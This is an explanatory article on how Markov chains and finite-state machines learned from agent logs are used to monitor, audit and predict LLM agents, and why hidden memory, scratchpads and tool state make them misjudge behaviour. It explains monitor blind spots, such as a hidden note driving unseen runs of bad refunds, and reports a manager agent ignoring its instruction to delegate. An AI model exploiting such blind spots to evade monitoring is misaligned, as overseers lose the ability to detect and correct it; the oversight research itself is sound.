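# Why trace-based behavioral models break down for agents with hidden persistent state

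## What is a trace-based model of an agent, and what does it assume?

A trace-based model of an AI agent is a small statistical model of its behavior that researchers estimate from logs of what the agent did. Most are Markov chains (a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them) or finite-state machines (a set of states with a list of the moves that can occur). Such a model may have only ten states, so a person can read it and a program can compute with it. It can be this small because it assumes that its current state contains everything in the past that affects what the agent does next. Agents that keep notes, reason in private or change databases can break this assumption, because the model leaves out part of what determines their behavior.

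### The agent loop

An agent here is a language model running in a loop. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the cycle. The language model receives a prompt, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. It responds with text, a tool call, or both. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the language model responds without a tool call. In the guide's example, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them and gets three failures, reads two files, makes an edit, reruns the tests, and reports that they pass. Engineers call the surrounding software the harness, and it supplies the prompts, the tools and any memory.

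A language model's context is the text it reads before producing an output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, explains that the harness resends the whole conversation with every request, so each prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The model itself carries nothing over between requests, so it can use information from step two at step five only by rereading it. A session is one continuous run with one context, and it ends when the harness resets that context. When a long session runs short of room in the context, however, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

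### From a trace to a table

Take an online shop with an agent that handles refunds. The shop is invented, but *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use tools, contains a retail agent much like it, which processes returns and exchanges through calls to an order database. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent takes six steps:

1. It asks for the order number, and the customer supplies it.
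2. It calls a tool that reads the order, which lists a kettle and a toaster delivered nine days ago.
3. It asks whether the refund should cover the kettle alone, and the customer says yes.
4. It calls a tool that reads the payment record, which shows 40 dollars paid by card for the kettle.
5. It calls the refund tool, which reports success.
6. It tells the customer that the money is on its way and ends the conversation.

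A trace is the recorded sequence of visible steps. Hardly any two conversations match word for word, so an analyst would learn little from counting exact steps. The analyst instead uses an abstraction, which is a rule that turns each detailed step or situation into one of a small set of labels. Four labels are enough for the shop, and the trace becomes Ask, Lookup, Ask, Lookup, Refund, Close. Real agents need more. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which rebuilds finite-state machines from agents' logs, found between 6 and 42 distinct symbols in the traces it covers. The visible state is the label that the model assigns to the agent's current situation.

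Estimating a chain then mostly means counting transitions. The kettle trace contains five: two from Ask to Lookup, and one each from Lookup to Ask, Lookup to Refund, and Refund to Close. Suppose the shop has 100 traces, all of which start with Ask and end with Close, and the counts are as follows, with each row's probabilities in brackets.

| Current state | to Ask | to Lookup | to Refund | to Close | Total |
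|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0 | 180 (0.90) | 0 | 20 (0.10) | 200 |
| Lookup | 100 (0.50) | 0 | 80 (0.40) | 20 (0.10) | 200 |
| Refund | 0 | 20 (0.25) | 0 | 60 (0.75) | 80 |

Each probability is a count divided by its row total. In the 20 moves from Refund back to Lookup, the refund tool returned an error and the agent checked the order again. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) calculates probabilities the same way for a household agent. From the state "in the kitchen, stove off", 31 of 184 transitions led to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85%.

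An analyst can use the table to calculate probabilities that no single row gives, such as the chance that a conversation ever reaches a refund call, without running the agent again. If *a* is that chance starting from Ask and *b* is the chance starting from Lookup, the rows give *a* = 0.9*b* and *b* = 0.4 + 0.5*a*, so *b* is about 0.73 and *a* is about 0.65.

### What the models are for

Monitoring is the use most directly relevant to safety. At each step, Wang and colleagues' monitor computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onward, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In their worked example, the chain gives a probability of 0.86, which is below the operator's threshold of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The refund shop could use the same method to monitor for refunds that no customer has confirmed.

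Auditors want to establish properties of an agent as a whole, often without seeing its internal workings. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of how likely a flight-booking agent is to book without the user's confirmation. Auditing from traces doesn't have to involve a Markov chain. In *AgentTrace* (2026), an auditor who cannot see the agent's private reasoning tries to infer which language model it uses by looking at the arguments it passes to tools and the errors that come back.

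Trace-based models can be used to predict an agent's behavior, which helps with ordinary engineering questions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agent traces, opens with a hypothetical financial company whose refund agent passes 72% of its benchmark trials. The company wants to know how reliable the agent would be with a larger step budget or a fallback search tool. A chain can at least estimate the answers, which the pass rate alone cannot provide. *ATLAS* (2026), which also learns chains from traces, lists comparing agents as another task that is hard without a behavioral model.

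### Three assumptions, often run together

All of these calculations multiply and add entries from one table, and they are valid only if three separate assumptions about that table hold.

The Markov property holds when, given the current state, the earlier past adds nothing to the prediction of the future:

P(next | current state, past) = P(next | current state)

For the refund agent, this means a Lookup leads to Refund with probability 0.40 whether it is the first lookup of the conversation or the fourth. The kettle trace gives some reason to doubt this, since the agent's first lookup led to a question and its second to a refund. One repair is to raise the model's order, which is the number of most recent steps it uses to predict the next one. The table above has order one. Order two would not help with the kettle, because an Ask came before the Lookup both times, but order three would distinguish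 the two lookups. However, the table grows quickly as the order rises. With ten labels, a table of order one has 10 rows and a table of order three has up to 1,000, and the logs will contain very few examples for many of those rows.

Whether the property holds depends on the choice of state as much as on the agent. If the state includes the entire context and the contents of every file and database the agent can reach, the property holds for almost any agent, because the language model has no other information to act on. Koohestani and colleagues' definition of a finite-state agent requires the state to contain all persistent information that can influence later decisions. But a state that includes the whole conversation almost never recurs, so there are almost no repeated transitions to count. A usable model needs states coarse enough to recur often, and it must then assume that the coarse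 labels leave out nothing important.

Time-homogeneity is the assumption that transition probabilities do not change over time. It can fail even when the Markov property holds. For example, the refund agent might close conversations more readily as its step limit approaches. At any given step, the next label may still depend only on the current one, but step ten needs a different transition table from step two. Similarly, if the shop tightens its refund policy in April, a table from March is out of date. Koohestani and colleagues list tools whose behavior changes over time as a limitation of their framework.

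Independence of runs is the assumption that one trace carries no information about another once the chain is known. It too can fail while the other assumptions hold. If someone had produced the shop's 100 traces by replaying 20 conversations five times each, with the randomness in the language model's output turned off, one chain might still describe every trace correctly, but the table would appear to be based on five times as much independent data as it is.

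Dependence between runs also distorts forecasts. If the runs of the agent that passes 72% of trials are independent, its chance of five successes in a row is 0.72⁵, or about 19%. But if the agent fails every run on days when the payment service is down and succeeds on all other days, five runs on the same day succeed or fail together, and the chance of five successes is 72%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves more generally that when runs share a hidden condition, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as the independent formula gives, and the chance that at least one succeeds is no higher than that formula gives.

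Notes saved between runs can break all three assumptions. If the refund agent saves a note on Monday and reads it on Tuesday, Tuesday's run depends on Monday's. As notes pile up over the weeks, the transition probabilities drift. Within Tuesday's conversation, the note may change what the agent does after Lookup, but the label Lookup stays the same.

### Hidden persistent state

The note is an example of hidden persistent state, which is information that lasts across steps and affects the agent's behavior but is absent from the model's visible state. This definition excludes random choice in the language model's output. That randomness also makes the next step uncertain, but it is fresh at every step, so the probabilities in the table already account for it. The definition also excludes the color of the kettle if the agent never acts on it. The color persists through the whole conversation,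 but leaving it out doesn't make the model's predictions worse.

Hidden persistent state is found in four places. A memory store is a set of files or a database that the agent writes to and reads from in later sessions. For example, when a customer returns, the refund agent might already have a note on file to ask for a photo of the damage. A scratchpad is text that the agent writes for its own later use, including its written reasoning, such as a remark at step two that the order is close to the return deadline. Tool state is the condition of the systems behind the tools, which earlier calls may have changed. In *ToolSandbox* (2024), another benchmark, an agent cannot search for a nearby restaurant while the internet connection is off. Lessons from the context come from in-context learning, in which the contents of a language model's context change its behavior without changing its weights.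 For example, two rejected refund calls can lead the agent to include an item number in every later call.

"Hidden" means hidden from a particular observer. In *τ-bench*, neither the agent nor the simulated customer can see into the order database, and the customer cannot see the agent's exchanges with its tools, but the benchmark's scoring program reads the database at the end. The banking agent in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) has to infer the state of the bank's records from tool outputs and what the customer tells it. In *RetailBench* (2026), a simulated supermarket, the agent cannot see customer demand or delayed deliveries, but it has a tool for writing long memory entries. An outsider who watched only the store's prices would see neither the simulator's hidden state nor the agent's memory.

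Someone modeling an agent can lose information about it at several points. Some information may never enter the trace. In Koohestani and colleagues' formal account, a run interleaves the agent's full configurations, including its memory contents, with its perceptions and actions. The trace keeps only the perceptions and actions. Their abstraction labels full configurations, but an analyst who has only traces has no configurations to label. Other information may enter the log in a form that the log's holder cannot read. Bolin explains that the Codex harness passes along the language model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, next to a readable summary, and that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt the reasoning.

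The log may also contain the fact, but the abstraction discards it. For example, a 40-dollar refund, a 4,000-dollar refund and a failed refund call all become Refund. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges that any mapping from agent runs to a Markov chain groups together different conditions of memory, tools and context, and that no one mapping is canonical. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to the validity of their own monitor, since too coarse an abstraction may omit delayed effects or dependence on history. An analyst can recover a discarded fact by going back to the log and splitting the label, which requires more traces, but relabeling cannot recover the Monday note if nobody logged it.

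## How are such models learned from agent traces, and how well do they predict?

Counting which label follows which can give a useful model even when the labels discard nearly everything in the log. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) of IBM Research ran a three-agent calculator application 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5 and graphed which tool call followed which. The graph made it easy to see that in most runs the manager agent did the arithmetic itself, although it had been instructed to delegate and not to call tools.

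The number of runs limits what such a graph can contain. To have a 95% chance of seeing a branch at least once, an analyst needs *n* runs such that (1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05, where *p* is the share of runs that take the branch. So 290 runs are enough for a branch that about 1% of runs take, but 30 runs are enough only if about 10% take it.

The best support for models of this kind comes from ProbGuard and *Automata from Agent Traces*, which uses automata to predict an agent's next step and whether the run will fail.

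### Estimating the probability of staying safe

*Pro2Guard* (2025), by Wang and Sun with Christopher Poskitt and Jiali Wei, first described ProbGuard, the monitor from the stove example above. Most of the results below are in a 2026 revision of the paper.

ProbGuard builds its states from predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the agent's situation. For example, one rule forbids a household agent to stay out of the kitchen beyond a set time while the stove is on. This rule yields three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. A state is one combination of answers, so three predicates give at most eight states. The chain stays small because ProbGuard takes the predicates from the safety rule, but the state omits any fact the rule doesn't mention, such as what the user asked for ten minutes ago.

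ProbGuard then counts the transitions between these states in a sample of runs. A plain count would give a probability of zero to any transition that happened not to occur in the sample. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every transition that could occur, a correction called Laplace smoothing:

P(*j* | *i*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from state *i* to state *j*, *n*ᵢ is the total number of moves out of *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of states that can follow *i*. Transitions that make no sense in the domain keep a probability of zero.

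In the refund shop, 80 of 200 moves out of Lookup went to Refund. If all four labels could come next, smoothing changes the estimated probability of that move from 0.400 to 81/204, or 0.397, and raises the probability of a second Lookup in a row, which never occurred, from 0 to about 0.005. The correction is harmless with 200 observations, but in a state that the agent visited only twice, it would give each unseen move a probability of at least 1/6. A state can therefore look dangerous simply because the agent rarely visited it.

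The monitor then needs, for each state, the probability *S* that a run continuing from there never becomes unsafe. *S* is 0 for an unsafe state and 1 for a finished run. For any other state it is the average of *S* over the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities:

*S*(*i*) = Σⱼ P(*j* | *i*) *S*(*j*)

This gives one equation per state, and standard software solves them together. In an example from the first version of the paper, a user tells the agent to heat a fork in the microwave. At the start, the chance of ever reaching the unsafe state, in which the fork is inside and the microwave is on, is 0.04. Once the agent has put the fork inside, it rises to 0.34. With a limit of 0.05, the monitor intervenes two steps before the microwave would come on.

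In the revised version, ProbGuard can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt when *S* falls below the operator's threshold. The warning names the rule, the current state and the risky transition, but the language model still chooses the next action. ProbGuard solves the equations in advance and looks up the answer at each step, which takes about 28 milliseconds with 16 states. This shortcut relies on the Markov property, since the lookup ignores how the agent reached the state.

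### Household agents and simulated cars

Wang and Sun tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent that ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Re-prompt when *S* is below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt when *S* is below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halt when *S* is below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
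| Halt when *S* is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt when *S* is below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Halting at the strictest threshold nearly eliminates unsafe runs, but at least 87% of runs then end without a violation but also without finishing the task. Re-prompting is a better tradeoff because it completes about as many tasks as the most lenient halting rule, with half the rate of unsafe runs.

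It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the chain, because the experiment didn't test giving the agent the same alert at random moments or at every step. A reminder about the stove may help whenever it arrives. The results show that a chain with very few states can time warnings well enough for them to be useful.

The driving tests used Apollo, a simulator whose controller combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. Because many traffic laws set deadlines, the researchers added a countdown to the state for those laws. In all seven scenarios, the monitor warned before the car broke the law or crashed. On runs that stayed safe, however, the false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

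The longest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 0.3, the only one of the three thresholds without false alarms, the seven warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a collision, three of them with less than a second left. One check takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest warning would arrive too late to use.

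Wang and Sun attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to estimation error. Another possible cause is that the model groups safe and dangerous situations into one state. Both then receive the same probability, so any threshold that flags the dangerous situations also flags the safe ones. The false-alarm rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

ProbGuard learned its chains from only 30 traces per household task or driving scenario. An event that occurs in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of never appearing in 30 traces. The household agent also ran with its randomness setting at zero. Language models still vary somewhat at that setting, as Fournier and colleagues note, but 30 such runs of one task may contain less independent information than 30 more varied runs would.

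The paper proves that, with enough traces, the learned chain's probability of staying safe lies within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. This guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household chains. A weaker form would require 185 to 1,016 traces for the driving chains. As the paper acknowledges, its experiments use fewer traces than these and test practical usefulness instead.

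Even 100,000 traces would not remove misspecification, the error that comes from using the wrong form of model. The proof defines the true probability as that of an unknown Markov chain over the same states, so it assumes that such a chain describes the agent. Wang and Sun state that the guarantee covers estimation error but not misspecification. Their warning about the Markov assumption therefore matters more than the small sample. If the predicates leave out something that affects the agent's later steps, collecting more traces only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong chain.

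### Merging histories by their last step

ProbGuard gets its states from a safety rule. Without such a rule, an analyst has to infer the states from traces, which may not be enough. *Language identification in the limit* (E. Mark Gold, 1967) considers a learner that sees the sequences a machine can produce, one at a time, and after each one guesses the full set. Gold proved that no method eventually settles on the right set for every finite-state machine. The task becomes possible if the learner also sees sequences labeled as impossible for that machine.

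Suppose the refund agent's logs contain runs with one, two and three lookups before a refund. The agent may have a limit of three lookups or no limit, and the analyst can't tell which from logs, because they contain only what the agent did. If the analyst's model allows any number of lookups but the limit is three, no future log will ever contradict the model. If the analyst always sets the limit at the longest run seen so far but there is no limit, the model will keep changing forever.

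Algorithms that depend on counterexamples do badly on such data. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, one of them produced a machine with 59,510 states from the traces of SWE-agent, a coding agent, because there was no evidence that any two histories were safe to merge. Another merged everything into a single state that allows any sequence.

The paper's own method avoids the problem with a fixed rule. It first arranges the traces in a tree, with one point for each distinct beginning of a run. It then merges all points that the agent reached by the same label. Finally, it drops any transition that occurred only once, unless that transition is the only way out of its state. In the kettle trace (Ask, Lookup, Ask, Lookup, Refund, Close), the tree has a starting point and six others. Merging leaves five states, one for the start and one for each label. The two lookups become the same state, even though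 Ask followed the first and Refund followed the second.

The result is in effect a first-order Markov chain. After any step, the machine's state is just the label of that step, so a prediction from the state is a prediction from the last label. The paper compared its machine with a predictor that uses only the last label, and the two agreed to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets. (A bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.)

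The model predicts well for how simple it is. The datasets cover coding, web browsing, desktop software and customer service, and their machines have 7 to 43 states. On five of the datasets, knowing the previous step reduces the average uncertainty about the next one from 2.44 bits to 0.93. Adding the machine's probabilities and most common continuations to gpt-4.1-mini's prompt also raised its accuracy at predicting a retail agent's next step from the run so far, from 27.6% to 65.1%.

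### Predicting failure

The usual measure for failure prediction is AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. On runs the predictor had not seen, *Automata from Agent Traces* reports values from 0.703 on a synthetic coding dataset to 0.941 on telecom customer service, with 0.799 on SWE-agent.

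The predictor behind these numbers is a collection of decision trees, not the chain alone. Its inputs are, for each state, how often the run visited it, how long the messages there were and how often errors occurred, plus five measures based on how improbable the run's transitions were. The paper also scored SWE-agent runs by transition probabilities only, using one chain for successful runs and another for failed ones. That gave an AUROC of 0.626, compared with 0.813 for the state-by-state features in the same test. On SWE-agent, then, the state machine is useful mainly for organizing other evidence from the log.

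In the paper's comparison with ProbGuard across five datasets, the new method had a mean AUROC of 0.817 and ProbGuard had 0.641. ProbGuard had no safety predicates for these datasets, so the researchers used the step labels as its states. They suggest that each state had too few visits for reliable estimates, but their own machines have only one more state, so the additional features more likely explain the gap.

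Prediction is also harder while a run is in progress. On SWE-agent, a simpler version of the predictor scored 0.773 on complete runs and 0.726 halfway through. The paper also describes a monitor that flags runs that keep cycling through the same few states. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.904 on SWE-agent. But 84.3% of SWE-agent runs fail, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

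### How much does earlier history add?

On SWE-agent, a predictor that uses earlier steps as well as the last one does much better, so the last step does not sum up the past. The first-order machine leaves 1.071 bits of uncertainty about the next step, while a regression that also uses the last seven steps leaves 0.686, about a third less. The gain is much smaller on ATBench, a set of traces for testing agent safety, where the same change lowers uncertainty from 1.243 to 1.162 bits.

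Looking even further back appears to improve prediction. *Automata from Agent Traces* also reports results for a small neural network that uses up to 50 earlier steps. The network predicted SWE-agent's next step correctly 85.0% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the machine. On telecom customer service, the figures were 81.2% and 61.8%. The two models' results come from separate experiments, though the test sets were the same size.

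Getting this information from a larger table takes a lot of data. The paper estimates that a second step of context lowers uncertainty for SWE-agent from 1.06 to 0.80 bits, and a third lowers it only to 0.79. On Mind2Web, a web-browsing dataset with just 500 traces, adding the second step raises the estimate from 0.74 to 0.79 bits. Extra information can't increase uncertainty on average, so the dataset probably has too few traces to fill the larger table.

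For failure prediction, however, basing the improbability measures on two steps of context instead of one lowered the mean AUROC by 0.021. Someone defending first-order models could reasonably cite this result, since predicting failure is closer to what an operator wants than predicting the next tool call.

However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the change affected only the improbability measures. The predictor's other features already add up visits and errors over the whole run, which gives it a summary of the past that a first-order chain lacks. In another test in the same paper, a longer history did help. A monitor that scored SWE-agent runs had an AUROC of 0.693 when it used their last two transitions and 0.825 when it used the last ten.

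Limited data can also let a small Markov chain predict better than a more accurate model, even when the Markov property is false. An older algorithm called Alergia keeps two histories apart when the steps that follow them differ enough in frequency. On WebArena, another web-browsing dataset, it finds 149 states, compared with 25 when histories are merged by their last step. This suggests that merging by the last step pools histories with different futures. Yet on eight of nine datasets, features computed from Alergia's model predicted failure less well than the same features computed from the last-step model. With more states, Alergia had fewer examples for each.

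All of these comparisons vary how much of the visible trace a model reads. An agent's private notes could have affected its behavior in every one of these experiments, and a longer window would capture only the part of their influence that had already appeared in earlier steps.

### Why perfect replay cannot tell four models apart

*Automata from Agent Traces* builds a single machine from the customer-service traces of four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) working on the same tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The machine's replay fitness, which is the share of steps in a trace for which it has a matching transition, was 1.000 for every model. The paper concludes that, within these tasks, the harness shapes the structure of behavior more than the language model does.

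Replay checks only whether a transition exists, not how often it occurs. If one version of the refund agent asks for confirmation before 95% of refunds and another asks before 5%, enough traces from each will produce the same set of transitions, and one machine will replay both perfectly. An auditor couldn't learn from the score how often the agent skips confirmation. The goodness-of-fit tests that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies to its chains do take frequency into account.

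A perfect score was also likely because the machine had learned from all four models. Machines built from one model's traces score slightly lower when replaying the other models' traces, averaging 0.962 to 0.990 in the three groups of tasks. The single-state machine that allows everything also scores 1.000, but the paper's machines are much stricter and reject at least 99.9% of real traces whose steps have been shuffled. They capture which steps can follow which, and the four models share most of that structure.

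The models differ in their transition probabilities, and these differences affect prediction. Failure predictors had a mean AUROC of 0.877 when trained and tested on the same language model, but 0.786 when tested on a different one. Predictors trained on o4-mini and tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, at 0.56 on airline tasks and 0.54 on retail tasks, barely better than guessing. If an operator replaces the language model behind an agent, the old machine could therefore still replay traces almost perfectly even though its failure predictions have become nearly worthless.

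## Why does hidden state make these models wrong?

Every trace-based model merges different situations, but merging does not always make the model wrong. *Finite Markov Chains* (Kemeny and Snell, 1976) gives the exact condition under which a merged model is still a Markov chain, and hidden persistent state usually violates that condition.

### When merging keeps the Markov property

Suppose that an agent's detailed situations do form a Markov chain, and that an analyst sorts them into groups, one for each label. Kemeny and Snell call the chain lumpable if the sequence of labels is also a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities, for every possible distribution of starting states. They prove that this happens exactly when any two states *s* and *s′* in the same group have the same probability of moving into each group *B*:

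P(next in *B* | *s*) = P(next in *B* | *s′*)

If the condition holds, knowing the exact state would not improve a forecast of the next label. Earlier labels can't improve it either, because they could help only by revealing something about the exact state. If the condition fails for some pair, runs that start in *s* and runs that start in *s′* need different probabilities for the same label, and no single table fits both.

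Kemeny and Snell illustrate this with the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day's weather depends only on the day before.

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" works because a nice day follows each with probability 1/4. But merging nice and snowy days into "no rain" fails because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy day with probability 1/4.

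The model fails because two days with the same label can need different forecasts, depending on the days before them. Suppose it rains on Monday but not on Tuesday. Tuesday is then equally likely to be nice or snowy, so the chance of rain on Wednesday is 0.375. If Wednesday is also dry or snowy rather than rainy, the chance of rain on Thursday is only 0.3, because two nice days never come in a row and Wednesday is therefore snowy with probability 0.8.

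ProbGuard, the monitor by Wang and Wei, uses the same state, "in the kitchen, stove off", for an agent that has come to boil an egg and one that has come to fetch a cup. It therefore gives both a 16.85% probability of turning on the stove next. If the real probability is close to 1 for the agent boiling an egg and close to 0 for the one fetching a cup, 16.85% is a fair average over the logs but wrong for every individual run.

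Exact lumpability is rare. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, cite a proof that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among all Markov chains. Roughly, this means that even a tiny change to a lumpable chain's probabilities will usually make it no longer lumpable. Small models can still be useful, since a nearly lumpable chain still gives nearly correct forecasts of the next step. The size of the error depends on how differently the merged states behave and how long the difference lasts.

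*The Critical Horizon* (2026) applies lumpability to multi-stage processes and to reasoning by language models. It treats lumpability as a modeling choice, because an analyst can always satisfy the condition by adding abstract states. That is true only when the analyst can observe the difference between the states that need splitting, and the paper's definition does start from observable states.

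### A note that the log omits

Suppose a customer of the refund shop makes three claims in one conversation. For each claim, the agent looks up the order, checks the payment record, and then pays or declines. It pays every claim if its note about the customer reads "approved" and declines every claim if the note reads "refused". Half of all customers have an "approved" note and half have a "refused" one. A customer's note stays the same for the whole run and doesn't appear in the log.

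In a fitted first-order chain, each payment check is followed by a payment or a refusal with equal probability. The chain therefore treats each decision as a separate coin toss. It gives three payments a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, but the true probability is 0.5. It also gives a probability of 0.75 to a mixture of payments and refusals, which no customer ever receives.

The gap widens as the number of claims grows. For ten claims, the probability of ten payments is about 0.001 under the chain, but the true probability is still 0.5. If a fraudster planted the "approved" notes, an auditor using the chain would conclude that long series of bad payments almost never happen.

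In terms of lumpability, the true state is a label together with a note. Lookup leads to a payment check under either note, so merging the two versions of Lookup is harmless. But the payment check leads to a payment with probability 1 under "approved" and 0 under "refused", so merging its two versions is enough to make the forecast for the whole run wrong. The average would still be 0.500 after a million more traces, because the error comes from misspecification rather than too little data.

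Raising the model's order helps if the order is high enough. Two routine steps, the lookup and the payment check, separate one decision from the next. A second-order model predicts each decision from only those two steps, so it still gives 0.5. A third-order model also uses the previous decision, which reveals the note. It gives the first payment a probability of 0.5 and each later one a probability of 1, so its result for three payments is correct.

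The same reasoning works for any number of routine steps. If *r* distinct steps always separate two decisions, the last *r* labels before a decision are the same under both notes, so every model of order *r* or less gives each option a probability of one half, and the lowest order that works is *r* + 1. An agent that reads files, runs searches and writes messages between two payments could easily take 20 steps, and the analyst would then need a model of order 21.

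### Gaps of any length

Often the number of steps in between isn't fixed. If the agent can repeat its lookup any number of times, some gaps will be longer than whatever order the analyst chooses. In those gaps, the steps the model conditions on are all lookups, whichever note the agent has.

The usual mathematical example is the even process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s between consecutive 0s is always even. After a 0, or after an even number of 1s, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After an odd number of 1s, the next symbol is always 1. Two hidden states are enough to generate the sequence, one for an even number of 1s since the last 0 and one for an odd number.

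An agent could behave like this too. Suppose one tool call locks an open payment record and opens a locked one, and the log labels both actions Toggle. The agent never messages the customer while the record is locked, so a message can come next only if the number of toggles since the last message is even. After 50 toggles in a row, a model has to look back at least 51 steps to determine whether a message can come next.

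*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, a study of how memory and randomness appear in measured sequences, explains why no finite order is enough. The process never produces 010, 01110 or any other sequence with an odd number of 1s between two 0s, so the list of forbidden sequences is endless. A table of order *k* can't enforce the rule for blocks of *k* or more 1s, because the last *k* symbols no longer show where the block began.

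*Inferring Markov Chains* fits Markov chains to the even process. With enough data, the first-order chain's probability that a 0 follows a 1, or that the agent sends a message after a toggle, converges to 1/4. The true probability is 1/2 if the record is open and 0 if it is locked, so 1/4 is wrong in both cases. The chain also gives a probability of 1/8 that any message will be followed by exactly one toggle and then another message, which never happens.

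When a behavioral model ignores an agent's memory, the agent's behavior looks more random than it is. For an observer who has followed the whole sequence, the average uncertainty about the next symbol of the even process is 2/3 of a bit. For the first-order chain, it is 0.87 bits. An analyst might attribute the difference to the language model's random output, but it comes entirely from leaving out the lock.

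Higher-order models get closer. According to *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, the excess uncertainty roughly halves for every two steps added to the window. But *Inferring Markov Chains* finds that orders 1 to 6 still miss the true value by a clear margin, and that getting near it takes about order 10. With two symbols, an order-10 table has 1,024 rows, while the process it approximates has only two hidden states and one coin.

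### Could a better summary of the past replace the hidden state?

Mathematicians call a sequence like this a function of a Markov chain. The chain moves from state to state, and the observer sees only a label for each state. *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains* (Blackwell and Koopmans, 1957) studies chains with four hidden states and two labels. It proves that, apart from certain special cases, the probabilities of eight sequences of at most four labels determine the probability of every longer sequence.

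So traces can contain enough information to predict an agent's visible behavior even when no table of finite order is exact. But the eight numbers do not always identify the hidden chain, because different transition matrices can produce the same visible behavior, and an analyst who has only labels cannot tell which one the agent has.

The result is also less practical for more complex agents. For *N* hidden states and *D* labels, sequences of up to 2(*N* − *D* + 1) labels are enough. An agent with 25 labels and a two-valued note that occasionally changes has 50 hidden states, so the limit is 52 labels. No realistic log has enough traces to estimate the probabilities of all such sequences directly.

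An analyst might instead replace the hidden state with a summary of the past. This works for the even process, because the summary only needs to record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. But Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) report in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* that the best possible prediction typically requires infinitely many summaries, even when the hidden chain has finitely many states.

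A small change to the refund example shows how that can happen. Suppose the agent pays 90% of claims under "approved" and 10% under "refused". The probability that it pays the next claim is 0.82 after one payment, 0.890 after two and 0.899 after three, and it approaches 0.9 without reaching it. A refusal cancels the evidence from one payment. The best forecast therefore depends on how many more payments than refusals there have been, and that number has no limit.

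The later values are so close together that a model could merge them with little loss of accuracy, so a good approximation may still be possible even though the set of summaries is infinite. Alergia, the algorithm that *ATLAS* uses, makes such an approximation, but it can recover the note only if some earlier visible step depended on it. Before the customer's first claim, no algorithm can do better than 0.5.

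### What a higher order costs

A Markov model of order *k* over *m* labels needs one row for each possible sequence of *k* labels, which makes *m*ᵏ rows. Each row has *m* − 1 free probabilities, because the last one has to bring the total to 1. The model therefore has

*m*ᵏ(*m* − 1)

free parameters. *Artificial Rosetta Stone* (2026), which uses Markov models to reconstruct sequences of notes in Indian ragas, works this out for seven notes: 42 parameters at order 1 and 14,406 at order 4. The paper adds that nobody should call a higher order better without discussing the sample size.

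Agents usually have more labels than a raga has notes. With 25 labels, about the middle of the range in *Automata from Agent Traces*, a model has 600 parameters at order 1, 15,000 at order 2, 375,000 at order 3 and about 234 million at order 5. At 100 steps per trace, an analyst would need over two million traces to observe even one transition per parameter at order 5. Order 5 is still far too low if 20 routine steps separate the agent's decisions.

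The formula overstates how many histories a model must learn when most sequences never occur. If the refund agent always takes the same 20 steps between decisions, only two histories can lead up to each later decision, one containing a payment and the other a refusal. An order-21 model is then easy to learn. But if the agent can do each step in two ways, there are 2²⁰ routes between decisions. With two possible decisions at the start, that makes about 2.1 million histories, and nearly all of them will be missing from the log.

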